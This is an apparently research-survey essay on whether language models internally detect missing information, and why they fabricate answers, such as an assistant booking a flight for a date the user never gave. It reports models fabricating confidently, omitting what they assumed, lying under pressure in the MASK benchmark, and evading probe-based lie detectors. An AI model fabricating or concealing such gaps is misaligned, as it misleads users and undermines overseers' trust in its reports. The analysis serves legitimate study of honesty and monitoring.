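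Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to detect whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both often worked, although need was much easier to detect for arithmetic than for the factual questions. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles in the later layers, at the last tokens before the reply. The researchers describe this as a gap between knowing and doing. They also traced individual problems and found that most mismatches arose between the model's internal assessment and the call.

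The angle probably adds little to the behavioural results. The table already shows that need and use were only loosely related, so it would be surprising if their directions had lined up. As with Du and Hu's cosines, unrelated directions would also give a near-right angle.

The conclusion that the mismatches arise in the second stage also assumes that the probe's output is the model's own assessment. Cheng and colleagues trained the probe on the correct labels, so it may combine information in the hidden state that the model itself never combines. A better probe would make fewer mistakes about need, so more of the mismatches would count as failures to act even though the model was the same. Testing whether the model itself uses the assessment that the probe reads out would take an intervention such as steering.

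### The date that nobody gave

None of these signals would prevent the 15 June booking. Booking a flight requires a tool, so even a perfect probe for tool need would indicate a tool call whether or not the user had given a date. Probe&Prefill would then begin the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question", which might make the model less likely to ask the user for the date it needs before making the call.

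A missing detail also differs from a missing tool. A model can tell that it has no tool for booking trains by comparing the request with the tools listed in its prompt. If it invents a tool, the software rejects the call at once. Invented names of tools or fields made up only about 0.1% to 2.1% of the calls by the models that Yeats and colleagues probed. A model without the right tool can still make errors that the software doesn't reject, either by using an unsuitable tool or by writing out a result as though a tool had produced it, which Healy and colleagues call tool bypass. When the right tool is missing, asking the user for more information wouldn't help, and the model should say that it can't do the task.

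To test directly whether a model registers a missing argument, researchers could start with complete booking requests and copies with the date deleted, similar to the weather requests in *StateAlign*. The model would write each tool call up to the date field, and a probe would read the hidden state just before the model fills in the value. Researchers would then apply the fabricated-cases test to the probe.

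The probe would probably succeed, because the model can copy the date from the user's message only in the complete requests. An observer could use that difference to detect that the date is missing, so it would count as an absence signal. But it would not show that the model represents the date as something it needs and lacks.

The passenger field offers a way to separate the two. If the user says nothing about passengers, the model has nothing to copy there either, but one passenger is usually a reasonable guess. Researchers could test whether the hidden state before an invented date differs from the state before a harmless default. They would need many kinds of fields, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by telling dates from numbers. If the two states were the same, the model would have registered only that the user hadn't supplied a value, not that it ought to ask for one.

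## What the signals have in common and how far they can be trusted

The table compares the six kinds of absence. The minimum AUROCs in its last column follow from published averages and abstention rates, so the true scores could be much higher.

| What is missing | Main models | Decodable | Used | Reportable | Did researchers run the fabricated-cases test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer in the passage | Flan-T5, Flan-UL2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | To some extent | Often, after a hint | No, but the signal was present in at least about half of the SQuAD fabrications |
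| A fact in the model's memory | Gemma 2, Llama 3 and 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes for unfamiliar names, weakly for familiar ones | Yes for unfamiliar names | Poorly | Nearly: 0.93 for guesses unrelated to the person, 0.69 for related ones |
| A valid answer (maths and code) | 11 open models, up to 70 billion parameters | Yes, but unevenly across kinds of question | Clearly in one of four models | In about half of replies, without a hint | No, but at least 0.78 to 0.98 on maths for three models |
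| A premise | DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and Qwen3, 7 to 14 billion | Yes, once the working has begun | Unknown | Sometimes, in the working | No, but at least 0.76 to 0.86 on simple problems and 0.55 to 0.65 on harder ones |
| An image | Nine open vision-language models | Yes for black or wrong images, unknown for no image | Unknown | Often by strong models, when asked | No, but nearly perfect for black images and at least 0.68 for wrong ones |
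| A detail in a request | Qwen3 and Gemma 3, 4 to 14 billion | Weakly for ambiguous instructions, unknown for missing arguments | Unknown | Partly, with many false alarms | Nearly, for one model, with a weak result |

Researchers have decoded some sign of a faulty or incomplete input in every row, though what they decoded in the last two rows wasn't quite the gap that matters most to users. Only the first three rows, where researchers altered hidden states and observed the replies, provide evidence that models use the signal.

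On passages and impossible maths questions, the signal tends to be weaker when the model fabricates than when it abstains, but it is still present. With passages and block-building instructions, a hint to check for missing information changed the model's replies much more than it changed what a probe could detect. These patterns suggest that the signal is real but is often overridden by the model's tendency to answer. However, the same patterns would appear if the probes were detecting something that merely accompanies missing information.

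### Wording and other surface cues

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task in 2019 as a safeguard against misleading probe scores. Researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the probe to predict those labels. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real property, it is flexible enough to learn nearly anything, and its success on the real property is weak evidence of how the model represents that property.

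Control tasks guard against overly powerful probes, which are less of a worry with a simple mean-difference direction than with a neural network. They don't help when incomplete inputs have their own vocabulary, as the unanswerable RepLiQA questions evidently do. A classifier that uses only the words is a better control for differences in vocabulary.

Research on truthfulness has run into similar problems. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two methods for reading a model's beliefs from its internal state and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They also argue that the methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models do have beliefs. If all the true sentences in a probe's training data are also sentences that most people accept, a probe that tracks popular opinion will score as well as one that tracks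 truth. Researchers can tell which they have found only by testing the probe on sentences where the two differ.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built such examples by having three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes on 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character.

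Missing information is easier to control than truthfulness, because researchers can delete a date from a request without knowing what the model believes.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how far misleading words can fool a probe. The probes detect whether a request needs outside information, whether that information needs processing, and whether the request changes anything, as a booking does. The researchers trained them on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probes got all three properties right on 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 ordinary test requests, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers that had only the text.

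They then wrote 220 requests with deceptive wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up the current stock, but the answer is in the request. On this set, the probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, and the text classifiers' accuracy fell to 36–39%. The hidden states therefore contained more information than the text classifiers could use, but the probes also relied heavily on wording.

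*Structured but Silent* is only weak evidence that models represent missing information independently of wording. The property it tests that is closest to missing information is whether the answer must come from outside. Of the 77 requests whose wording was misleading about this, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B got 56 right and the best text classifier got 50, a difference that could easily be chance. The probe had a much clearer advantage in detecting whether a request changes anything, scoring 97% against the classifier's 79%. The paired MuSiQue questions are better evidence because their words alone gave no clue.

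### What the output already contains

Even a genuine signal may be of little use to a monitor if the output already reveals the same thing. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to a strong detector that has no access to them. In one task, they gave Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of hacking techniques and software weaknesses and asked for the official identifiers. They counted a reply as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. In the other, the models answered multiple-choice cybersecurity questions.

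The output-based detector combined the answer, its format, the full text, the prompt, and measures of confidence such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. The table shows AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Task and model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Identifiers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
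| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

For Llama, hidden states added 0.004 to the output-based detector's score on identifiers and 0.039 on multiple choice. The first gain looks negligible partly because the detector was already within 0.029 of the maximum score of 1. Hidden states closed 14% of that gap, similar to the 17% they closed of the 0.231 gap on multiple choice.

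The output-based detector also did unusually well on identifiers, because the same ones could appear in the training and test data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers in the reply reached 0.983. It had probably learned which identifiers were fake, which wouldn't help it detect new ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how well the detectors would work on identifiers they hadn't seen. Their result is a good reason not to treat a probe's AUROC as its added value, but it doesn't show that hidden states are nearly useless for detecting fabrication.

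*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a case in which measures of the output fail almost completely to detect fabrication. Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 500 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and 88% to 93% of the replies were confident fabrications. Chauhan scored the replies in 15 ways, using agreement between repeated answers, token probabilities and the judgement of other language models. The best AUROC for any model was 0.59. GPT-4o's own estimate of whether its answer was true scored 0.33, so it tended to rate fabrications higher than acceptable replies.

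A probe on the last of Llama's 32 layers did no better than chance, at 0.43. Probes on layers 8 and 24 reached 0.63 and 0.61, but a probe on layer 16 scored only 0.47. After a correction for testing four layers, only the result for layer 8 was clearly above chance.

Chauhan's experiment shows how hard it is to predict which unanswerable questions a model will handle properly. It provides little evidence about whether the model registers that they are unanswerable, or whether an absence signal exists in an intermediate layer and disappears before the output. All 500 questions were unanswerable, so the AUROC compares the fabricated replies with the few acceptable ones, of which Llama gave only 36. A perfect absence signal would be equally strong in both groups and would score 0.5. Chauhan also trained the main probe on whether answers to trivia questions were correct, which is a different property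 from whether a question can be answered.

Wagner compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones. One classifier was trained on the model's confidence in its answer, measured by the average probability of the answer's tokens and the spread of probabilities for the first token. Its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.67 on SelfAware, far below the hidden-state probes, and 0.50 to 0.58 on the Reddit questions with false assumptions. Asking the models whether they could answer correctly worked better on SelfAware, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the Qwen models.

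These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that an output score was almost as useful as a probe on questions about passages. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of an abstention, while Wagner measured the model's confidence in the answer it gave. A model may come close to abstaining, begin an answer instead, and then give each further word of that answer a high probability. A monitor that measures only confidence in the answer would not detect that the model had nearly abstained.

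### Whether the signal changes what the model does

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) examines a related signal that predicts whether a model's maths reasoning will end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, a linear probe on the hidden state from the first reasoning step reached an AUROC of 0.787 on 89 problems, while a classifier given only the text of that step reached 0.590. The model's stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

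Part of the early signal may reflect how hard the problem is. To control for this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so the probe detected more than difficulty. But this comparison used complete solutions, so it doesn't show what the probe detected at the first step.

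They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers, in four ways:

- **Steering:** they subtracted the probe's direction while the model reasoned. Accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and in the smaller model it fell by six at the highest strength.
- **Selection:** they generated up to 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, Qwen2.5 3B got 62% right, compared with 75% when they took the most common answer.
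- **Revision:** they asked the model to try again. Doing this every time lowered accuracy by three points, and doing it only for answers known to be wrong raised it by one.
- **Patching:** they replaced hidden states with states from a successful attempt at the same problem, or blended the two. An even blend reduced Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" and compare it to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it.

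That conclusion is too strong, because all four experiments measured whether the model solved the problem. A signal that a mistake is likely could affect how confident the model sounds without containing the correct calculation. Similarly, when information is missing, such as the date of a user's flight, changing the hidden states can't supply it but could make the assistant ask for it. Patching also replaces much more than the error signal, so the damage it caused doesn't show whether the model uses that signal.

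In contrast, one of the same patching experiments found that subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems. If that was the sample size, the model got only two more answers right, which may well be chance.

The steering experiments on unfamiliar names and impossible questions are more relevant, because they measured whether the model abstained or pointed out the problem. No such experiments support the probes for missing premises, images and request details, so these probes may be detecting something that the model doesn't use.

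### One signal or several

If every kind of missing information produced the same signal, a single probe could cover all six cases. Wagner tested whether a model distinguishes questions it will get wrong from questions that have no answer. The table shows two average scores for Gemma 2 2B on SelfAware, with zero as the overall average.

| Questions | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score from hidden states |
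|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Unlike confidence, the answerability score distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones but is similar for answerable questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The other four models showed much the same pattern. It also persisted when Wagner trained the probe without any wrongly answered questions, so the training labels had not caused the two answerable groups to score similarly.

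Wording is a strong cue in SelfAware, however, and a probe that detected only style would produce the same pattern.

Wagner also used questions about capitals, languages and currencies in which only the named entity changed. Sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B detected the unknown cases with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00, while the model's output uncertainty scored 0.42 to 0.55. For capitals, the features still scored 0.96 on a subset where a measure of prominence did not help detect them. This is better evidence that a signal for unknown entities can be separate from low confidence, and that it reflects more than how famous the entity is.

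Wagner tested probes on kinds of question they weren't trained on, and the results suggested some overlap between the signals. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on questions about invented countries, and a probe trained on those questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The SelfAware probe also scored 0.65 to 0.70 on questions with false assumptions, close to the 0.69 to 0.73 scored by similar probes trained on those questions. Heindrich and colleagues found that probes transferred fairly well from one set of passages to another, but the results were more erratic when they moved from passages to equations and people's ages.

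The most plausible explanation is that models have several partly overlapping signals. None of the studies described here trained a probe on one of the six kinds of absence and tested it on all the others, so it's unclear how much the signals overlap.

Wagner's results give a reason to use more than one score when deciding whether a model should answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Wagner looked for rules that let through at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most half of wrong answers. A threshold on confidence alone kept 31% of the correct answers, separate thresholds for confidence and answerability kept 75%, and a single score combining the two signals kept 81%. But the test included only 16 correct answers, so these percentages represent 5, 12 and 13 answers.

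### What a model can report

Models flagged many more questions that a passage couldn't answer after a hint, but the same approach worked badly on questions with false assumptions. Wagner tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 such questions and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case wrongly claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the faulty questions and 78% of the sound ones.

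Wagner then gave Llama the instruction only when a hidden-state probe rated a question as suspect. Llama challenged 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. Precision, usually defined as the share of challenges aimed at a faulty question, rose from 56% to 75%, although Wagner describes it as roughly tripling. Even this smaller improvement shows that the hidden states contained information that the model didn't express when asked.

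*Structured but Silent* also compares the probes with the models' own answers. Given four examples, the models named all three properties of a request correctly 54% to 69% of the time, compared with more than 92% for the probes. Choo and colleagues conclude that the models represent these properties without reliably expressing them. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, and the labels follow special rules. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user probably wants to book one. Classifiers that read only the text also beat the models' own answers, with accuracy of at least 83%. Much of the difference may therefore come from training on the labels, so the probes' higher scores don't show that the models had worked out the properties but failed to express them.

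*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests how a signal could be decodable but hard to report. Its researchers estimated how a small change at each layer affects the model's chance of producing a given word, at that point or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction for each word, which they used to split a concept's internal representation into two parts, one made up of a few word directions and one containing the rest.

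In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model replied, they replaced its choice with another item in the hidden states. When they swapped only the part made up of word directions, the new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else with a change of the same size. The word-direction part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the concept's representation.

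The researchers defined the word directions by their effect on output, so some connection with what the model reports is unsurprising. The comparison still shows that a representation can be mostly outside the part of the hidden state that drives reports. A probe can use all of the hidden state, so it could detect that information is missing even when the model would have trouble saying so.

Another experiment may explain why hints help. The model read the same passage with different questions. When it had to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the leading word directions. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, it did have "adjective" among those directions while reading the passage. The model used the property both times, but the question determined whether the property took a form the model could report.

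Missing information might work in the same way. A hint to check the passage could move an existing signal into the reportable part of the hidden state without making it any easier for a probe to read. Researchers could test this by looking for directions for words such as "missing" or "unknown" in cases where the model fabricates information, with and without the hint.

### Evidence from open models

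Almost all of this evidence comes from models with public weights, because outside researchers can't normally read the hidden states of a closed model. Most of these models have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest have around 70 billion. Anthropic's work on Claude is the main exception, but outsiders can't repeat those experiments on the same models.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) offers some evidence on larger models, although it concerns lying rather than missing information. It tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models.

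Every detector that used hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on 13 models that had learned hidden beliefs in training. A judge that read the models' reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

Larger models may have signals that are just as easy to read as those in smaller models, but training can change how well a detector works. Commercial assistants go through extensive post-training, so a high AUROC on an open model with 8 billion parameters is only weak evidence that a detector would work on them. The assistants' developers can read the hidden states and could run the fabricated-cases test.

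## Why a model answers anyway, and whether that is dishonest

There are at least four explanations for why a model answers when it could have said that something was missing, and each makes a prediction that researchers can check:

- Tests and training give points for right answers and none for "I don't know", so guessing pays. In that case, changing the scoring should reduce fabrication.
- Post-training teaches models to be helpful, which usually means giving an answer. Base models should then show a smaller gap between what their hidden states contain and what they write.
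- Models acquire the absence signal by learning to predict text, but nothing connects it to abstaining. The gap should then already exist in base models.
- People seldom write "I don't know" in the texts that models learn from. Adding examples should then help.

These explanations concern different stages of training, so more than one can be true.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue for the scoring explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Guessing is therefore the better choice however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they checked give no credit for "I don't know". Developers compare models and training methods by such scores, so the incentive can affect a model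 even if nobody trains it on the tests.

They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four commercial models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 short factual questions. The table, calculated from the paper's published scores, shows what the models did when the prompt didn't mention scoring.

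| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

When the prompt stated a reward for abstaining, the models abstained more as the reward rose, but they still answered too often. At the setting equivalent to a penalty of 3, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at that setting means that fewer than three quarters of the answers they gave were right.

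That experiment changed only the prompt. Other researchers have changed the reward during training. They often use a method that samples several replies to a question, then makes those scoring above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a group has one right answer, two wrong ones and one abstention. If right answers earn a point and all other replies earn zero, the average is 0.25, so the abstention becomes less likely. If wrong answers instead lose a point, the average is −0.25, so the abstention becomes more likely. In *TruthRL* (2025), abstention soon fell to nearly zero under the first kind of reward but stayed at a meaningful level under the second.

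*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstain on everything. *KARL* (2026) explains how this can happen. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores best in those groups. The model may then stop attempting answers before it finds correct ones. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) offers a theory of such collapses into constant abstention, as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

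*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3 8B equally for a right answer and for an expression of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before, but it then abstained on 55.2% of one set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of hard science questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Always abstaining would have earned full marks, so the scoring alone can't explain why the model kept answering. The researchers' explanation is that keeping its confident answers let the model earn the reward with the smallest change in behaviour.

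Changing the scoring can reduce fabrication, but this doesn't show that the usual scoring caused it. A reward for abstaining could create a connection between the absence signal and abstaining where none existed before. *TruthRL* provides better evidence about the cause, because rewarding only right answers removed abstentions that the model had been making.

Most of these experiments used questions with a right answer, but whether 15 June is wrong depends on what the user had in mind. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their theory, and their example is a user who asks about phones but means landlines. Their point about incentives still applies, because a test that gives no credit for clarifying questions also discourages an assistant from asking for the date.

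### What base models do

The helpfulness and missing-connection explanations make opposite predictions about base models, and the evidence so far mostly favours the missing connection. The base models that Du and Hu tested already had the signal for impossible questions, and the base versions of Gemma 2 had a feature for unfamiliar names but still made up facts about them. Post-training seems to have partly supplied that connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which made up a sport for Michael Batkin when completing plain text but not in a chat.

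Kalai and colleagues' theory of pretraining gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a model's training text states people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further statements would then be about people whose birthday hasn't appeared yet, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a base model reproduces the pattern of the text, about 20% of the birthdays it states will also be for such people, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

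The argument holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many admissions of ignorance. A model could avoid these mistakes by answering "I don't know" for every unfamiliar person, but then its answers would no longer match that text, in which the writer often does know the date. Learning to predict text therefore does little to make a model abstain, even if its hidden states mark a name as unfamiliar.

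However, the comparison with base models is not entirely fair, because completing a sentence about someone's birthplace gives a model little opportunity to abstain. A proper test would measure the signal and the rate of fabrication on the same inputs before and after post-training, which none of the studies described here did.

Post-training may also weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The probabilities that the base GPT-4 model gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This evidence comes from one old model answering four-option questions. The effect probably depends on the training, which may be why Qwen3-VL 8B fabricated far fewer answers about black images than its predecessor.

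Post-trained models do have a connection between the signal and abstaining, since steering made Gemma 2 2B decline and hints made several models abstain more, all without retraining. But the connection is often too weak to change the reply, or depends on what the prompt asks for.

### Examples of admitting ignorance

According to Kalai and colleagues' analysis, adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not resolve most hallucinations in base models, for the reason given above. This suggests that a shortage of such examples is not the main cause of fabrication in those models.

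Post-training examples do help, but mainly with the kind of missing information they show. After Cheang and colleagues' training, Llama 3 8B declined most questions about people it knew little about, but far fewer of those where its wrong answers resembled real recall. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with black images, but it didn't learn to decline questions when given the wrong image.

A model may also need examples of saying "I don't know" before a reward for it can work. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, reinforcement learning alone failed to reduce fabrication on open-ended questions because the model so rarely wrote "I don't know" that there was almost nothing to reward. The scarcity of examples and the scoring can therefore reinforce each other.

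### Is the invented date a lie?

On the standard account, lying means saying something you believe to be false so that someone else will accept it as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models contradict their own beliefs, adopts this definition from the philosopher James Mahon. The definition excludes hallucinations that the model doesn't believe to be false.

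Suppose the assistant enters 15 June and then writes, "I've booked your flight to Paris for 15 June." That sentence is true, because the booking made it true. What is false is the impression that the user chose the date, or that the assistant had some reason for it. Several descriptions could fit, depending on what the assistant writes and what lies behind it:

| Description | What it would mean for the date |
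|---|---|
| Lying | The assistant writes "I've booked the date you asked for", believes that the user gave no date, and intends the user to accept the claim. |
| Misleading by omission | It reports the booking truthfully but leaves out that it picked the date itself. |
| Bullshit, which for the philosopher Harry Frankfurt is speech indifferent to truth | It enters any date that makes the call valid, and whether the user wants that date has no influence on the choice. |
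| Confabulation | It produces a date without enough information to support one, and without any aim to mislead. |

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated attempts, which indicates that the model has no stable belief behind them. An assistant that enters a different flight date on each run probably has no belief about when the user wants to fly, but it may still have something like a belief that the user gave no date. The case for calling the booking dishonest depends on this second belief, and the absence signal is the only candidate for it.

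### Whether an absence signal is a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling something inside a model a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that nothing in language models meets them. They reject the common argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text, since evolution selected humans for reproducing and we still came to track the truth about many things.

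**Accuracy** requires that the decoded representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs, such as whether a short message contains a date. Absence signals do fairly well for passages, unfamiliar names and impossible questions. But a probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reason. In earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein, probes for truth were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60% when negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", were added.

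**Coherence** requires the representation to stay the same when only the wording changes, and to be consistent with related claims. "Book me a flight to Paris" and "I need to fly to Paris" should produce the same signal about the missing date. A model that represents "the user gave no date" as true should represent "the user gave a date" as false. Researchers have hardly tested absence signals for coherence.

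**Uniformity** requires that one decoding method work across subjects. The evidence is mixed, since probes transferred well between sets of passages but erratically from passages to equations. This condition is partly practical, because researchers would have little use for a belief they had to decode differently in every subject. A model that fails it might still track what is missing through several separate signals.

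**Use** requires that the representation affects the output in the way a belief would. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model must choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then picks the newspaper, that is evidence of use. In the flight example, researchers could weaken the absence signal in an assistant that asks for the date and see whether it starts booking flights without one.

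A model could use an internal signal of missing information without being honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs. A fabricated date therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the signal, because it could have used it to choose a plausible date. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to change the signal and examine more than whether the model abstains.

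By these standards, the signals for unfamiliar names and unanswerable passages are somewhat belief-like, because they are fairly accurate and models use them to some extent. Nobody has yet shown that a signal for the missing flight date is even accurate.

### Honesty, competence and disclosure

The case for calling fabrication dishonest is strongest when a model writes the problem down in its reasoning and then leaves it out of the reply, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the question about Mariah's yarn. If a person did that, their notes would be enough for us to say they had concealed a problem they knew about. If a model's hidden states contain an accurate signal of the problem, and that signal affects other outputs and the model reports it when asked, it seems arbitrary to excuse the model because it didn't write the problem down.

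Most of the evidence falls short of that. In the Karpathy example, the absence signal was itself suppressed, and Flan-UL2's near-abstentions look more like close decisions than concealment. If a customer's complaint is in a company's records but the employee answering the phone never receives it, the employee isn't lying when they say there have been no complaints. The fault is in how the company passes on information. A model has a similar fault when an absence signal doesn't reach the reply, and calling that a lie would suggest an intention for which there is no evidence.

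Whether the assistant lied or confabulated hardly matters to the traveller, who has a ticket for a day they didn't choose and wasn't warned. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams, but a customer, unlike an examiner, doesn't expect guessing. The assistant could have written, "You didn't give a date, so I chose 15 June." That would have prevented the false impression in either case.

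A duty to disclose has limits too. An assistant that reported every default, including one passenger and economy class, would make the assumption that matters hard to notice. If the model has no signal that anything is missing, as may have happened with Karpathy, it can't disclose the gap when it answers, and the developer can only give a general warning. But where an assistant can check whether the user gave a date, the case for telling the user that it assumed one is convincing, whether or not the model has beliefs.

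It is therefore reasonable to call some replies dishonest when they leave out a problem the model has already written down. For most fabrication, including the invented date, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the reply misleads the user and the model's training failed to prevent it.

### How MASK would classify the date

MASK contains 1,500 situations that put a model under pressure to say something false, such as a request to write a misleading press statement. The test has three steps:

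1. The model responds to the pressured request.
2. In separate conversations, the evaluators ask the model about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict or the model says it doesn't know, they record that it has no belief.
3. Another model extracts the claim from each response. If the pressured claim differs from the belief, the response counts as a lie.

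Well-known models from 2024 and early 2025 lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of the situations. When Ren and colleagues later removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the test's labels 83.6% of the time.

Under this definition of lying, evasions and cases where the model has no belief don't count as lies, so a model can get a good honesty score by having few stable beliefs. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, had the lowest rate of lying (13.1%), but it was explicitly honest only 13.9% of the time. The remaining 73% were evasions, refusals or cases with no belief. Ren and colleagues therefore also report results that leave out the cases with no belief.

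The flight request wouldn't normally appear in MASK, because nothing in it pushes the assistant to deceive anyone. MASK builds the intent to mislead into its situations and doesn't check for it separately. If evaluators applied the same method anyway, the result would depend on which fact they chose to test:

| Fact tested | Answer when asked neutrally | What the assistant told the user | Classification |
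|---|---|---|---|
| The date the user wants | "15 June" every time | "I've booked 15 June" | Honest |
| The date the user wants | Varying dates, or "I don't know" | "I've booked 15 June" | No belief, so not a lie |
| Whether the user gave a date | "No" | "I've booked 15 June" | Evasive, so not a lie |
| Whether the user gave a date | "No" | "I've booked the date you asked for" | Lie |

In the first row, a model that makes up the same date every time counts as honest, because its statement matches its apparent belief. The kind of reply in the third row is probably the most common, and MASK's only category for it is evasion, because MASK measures explicit falsehoods and not omissions.

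The neutral question of whether the user gave a date also tells the assistant what to check, as the hints did in the experiments on passages. An assistant that answers "no" may therefore not have registered the gap when it filled in the field. MASK skips the neutral question in one group of situations, where the facts are in the prompt and the evaluators assume that the model believes them. Treating the missing date the same way, because anyone can see that it isn't in the message, would assume that the model registered the gap, which is what is in dispute. Probing the assistant just before it fills in the date field could help test that assumption.

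## Turning the signal into a question or a refusal

A developer who wants an assistant to stop inventing flight dates can change the prompt, use a probe to hold back some replies, steer the hidden states, or train the model differently. Anyone can try changing the prompt on any assistant. The other methods require access to the model's hidden states or weights, and if the model is closed, usually only its developer has that access.

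| Where the remedy acts | Access it needs | What it assumes about the signal | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text of the conversation | A request to check makes the model produce the signal or use it | The model also finds fault with complete requests |
| Probe that gates the reply | Hidden states and labelled examples | An observer can decode it, even if the model doesn't use it | False alarms, and thresholds that don't suit new kinds of request |
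| Steering | Control of the hidden states during generation | The direction affects the reply | The model rejects valid requests or writes nonsense |
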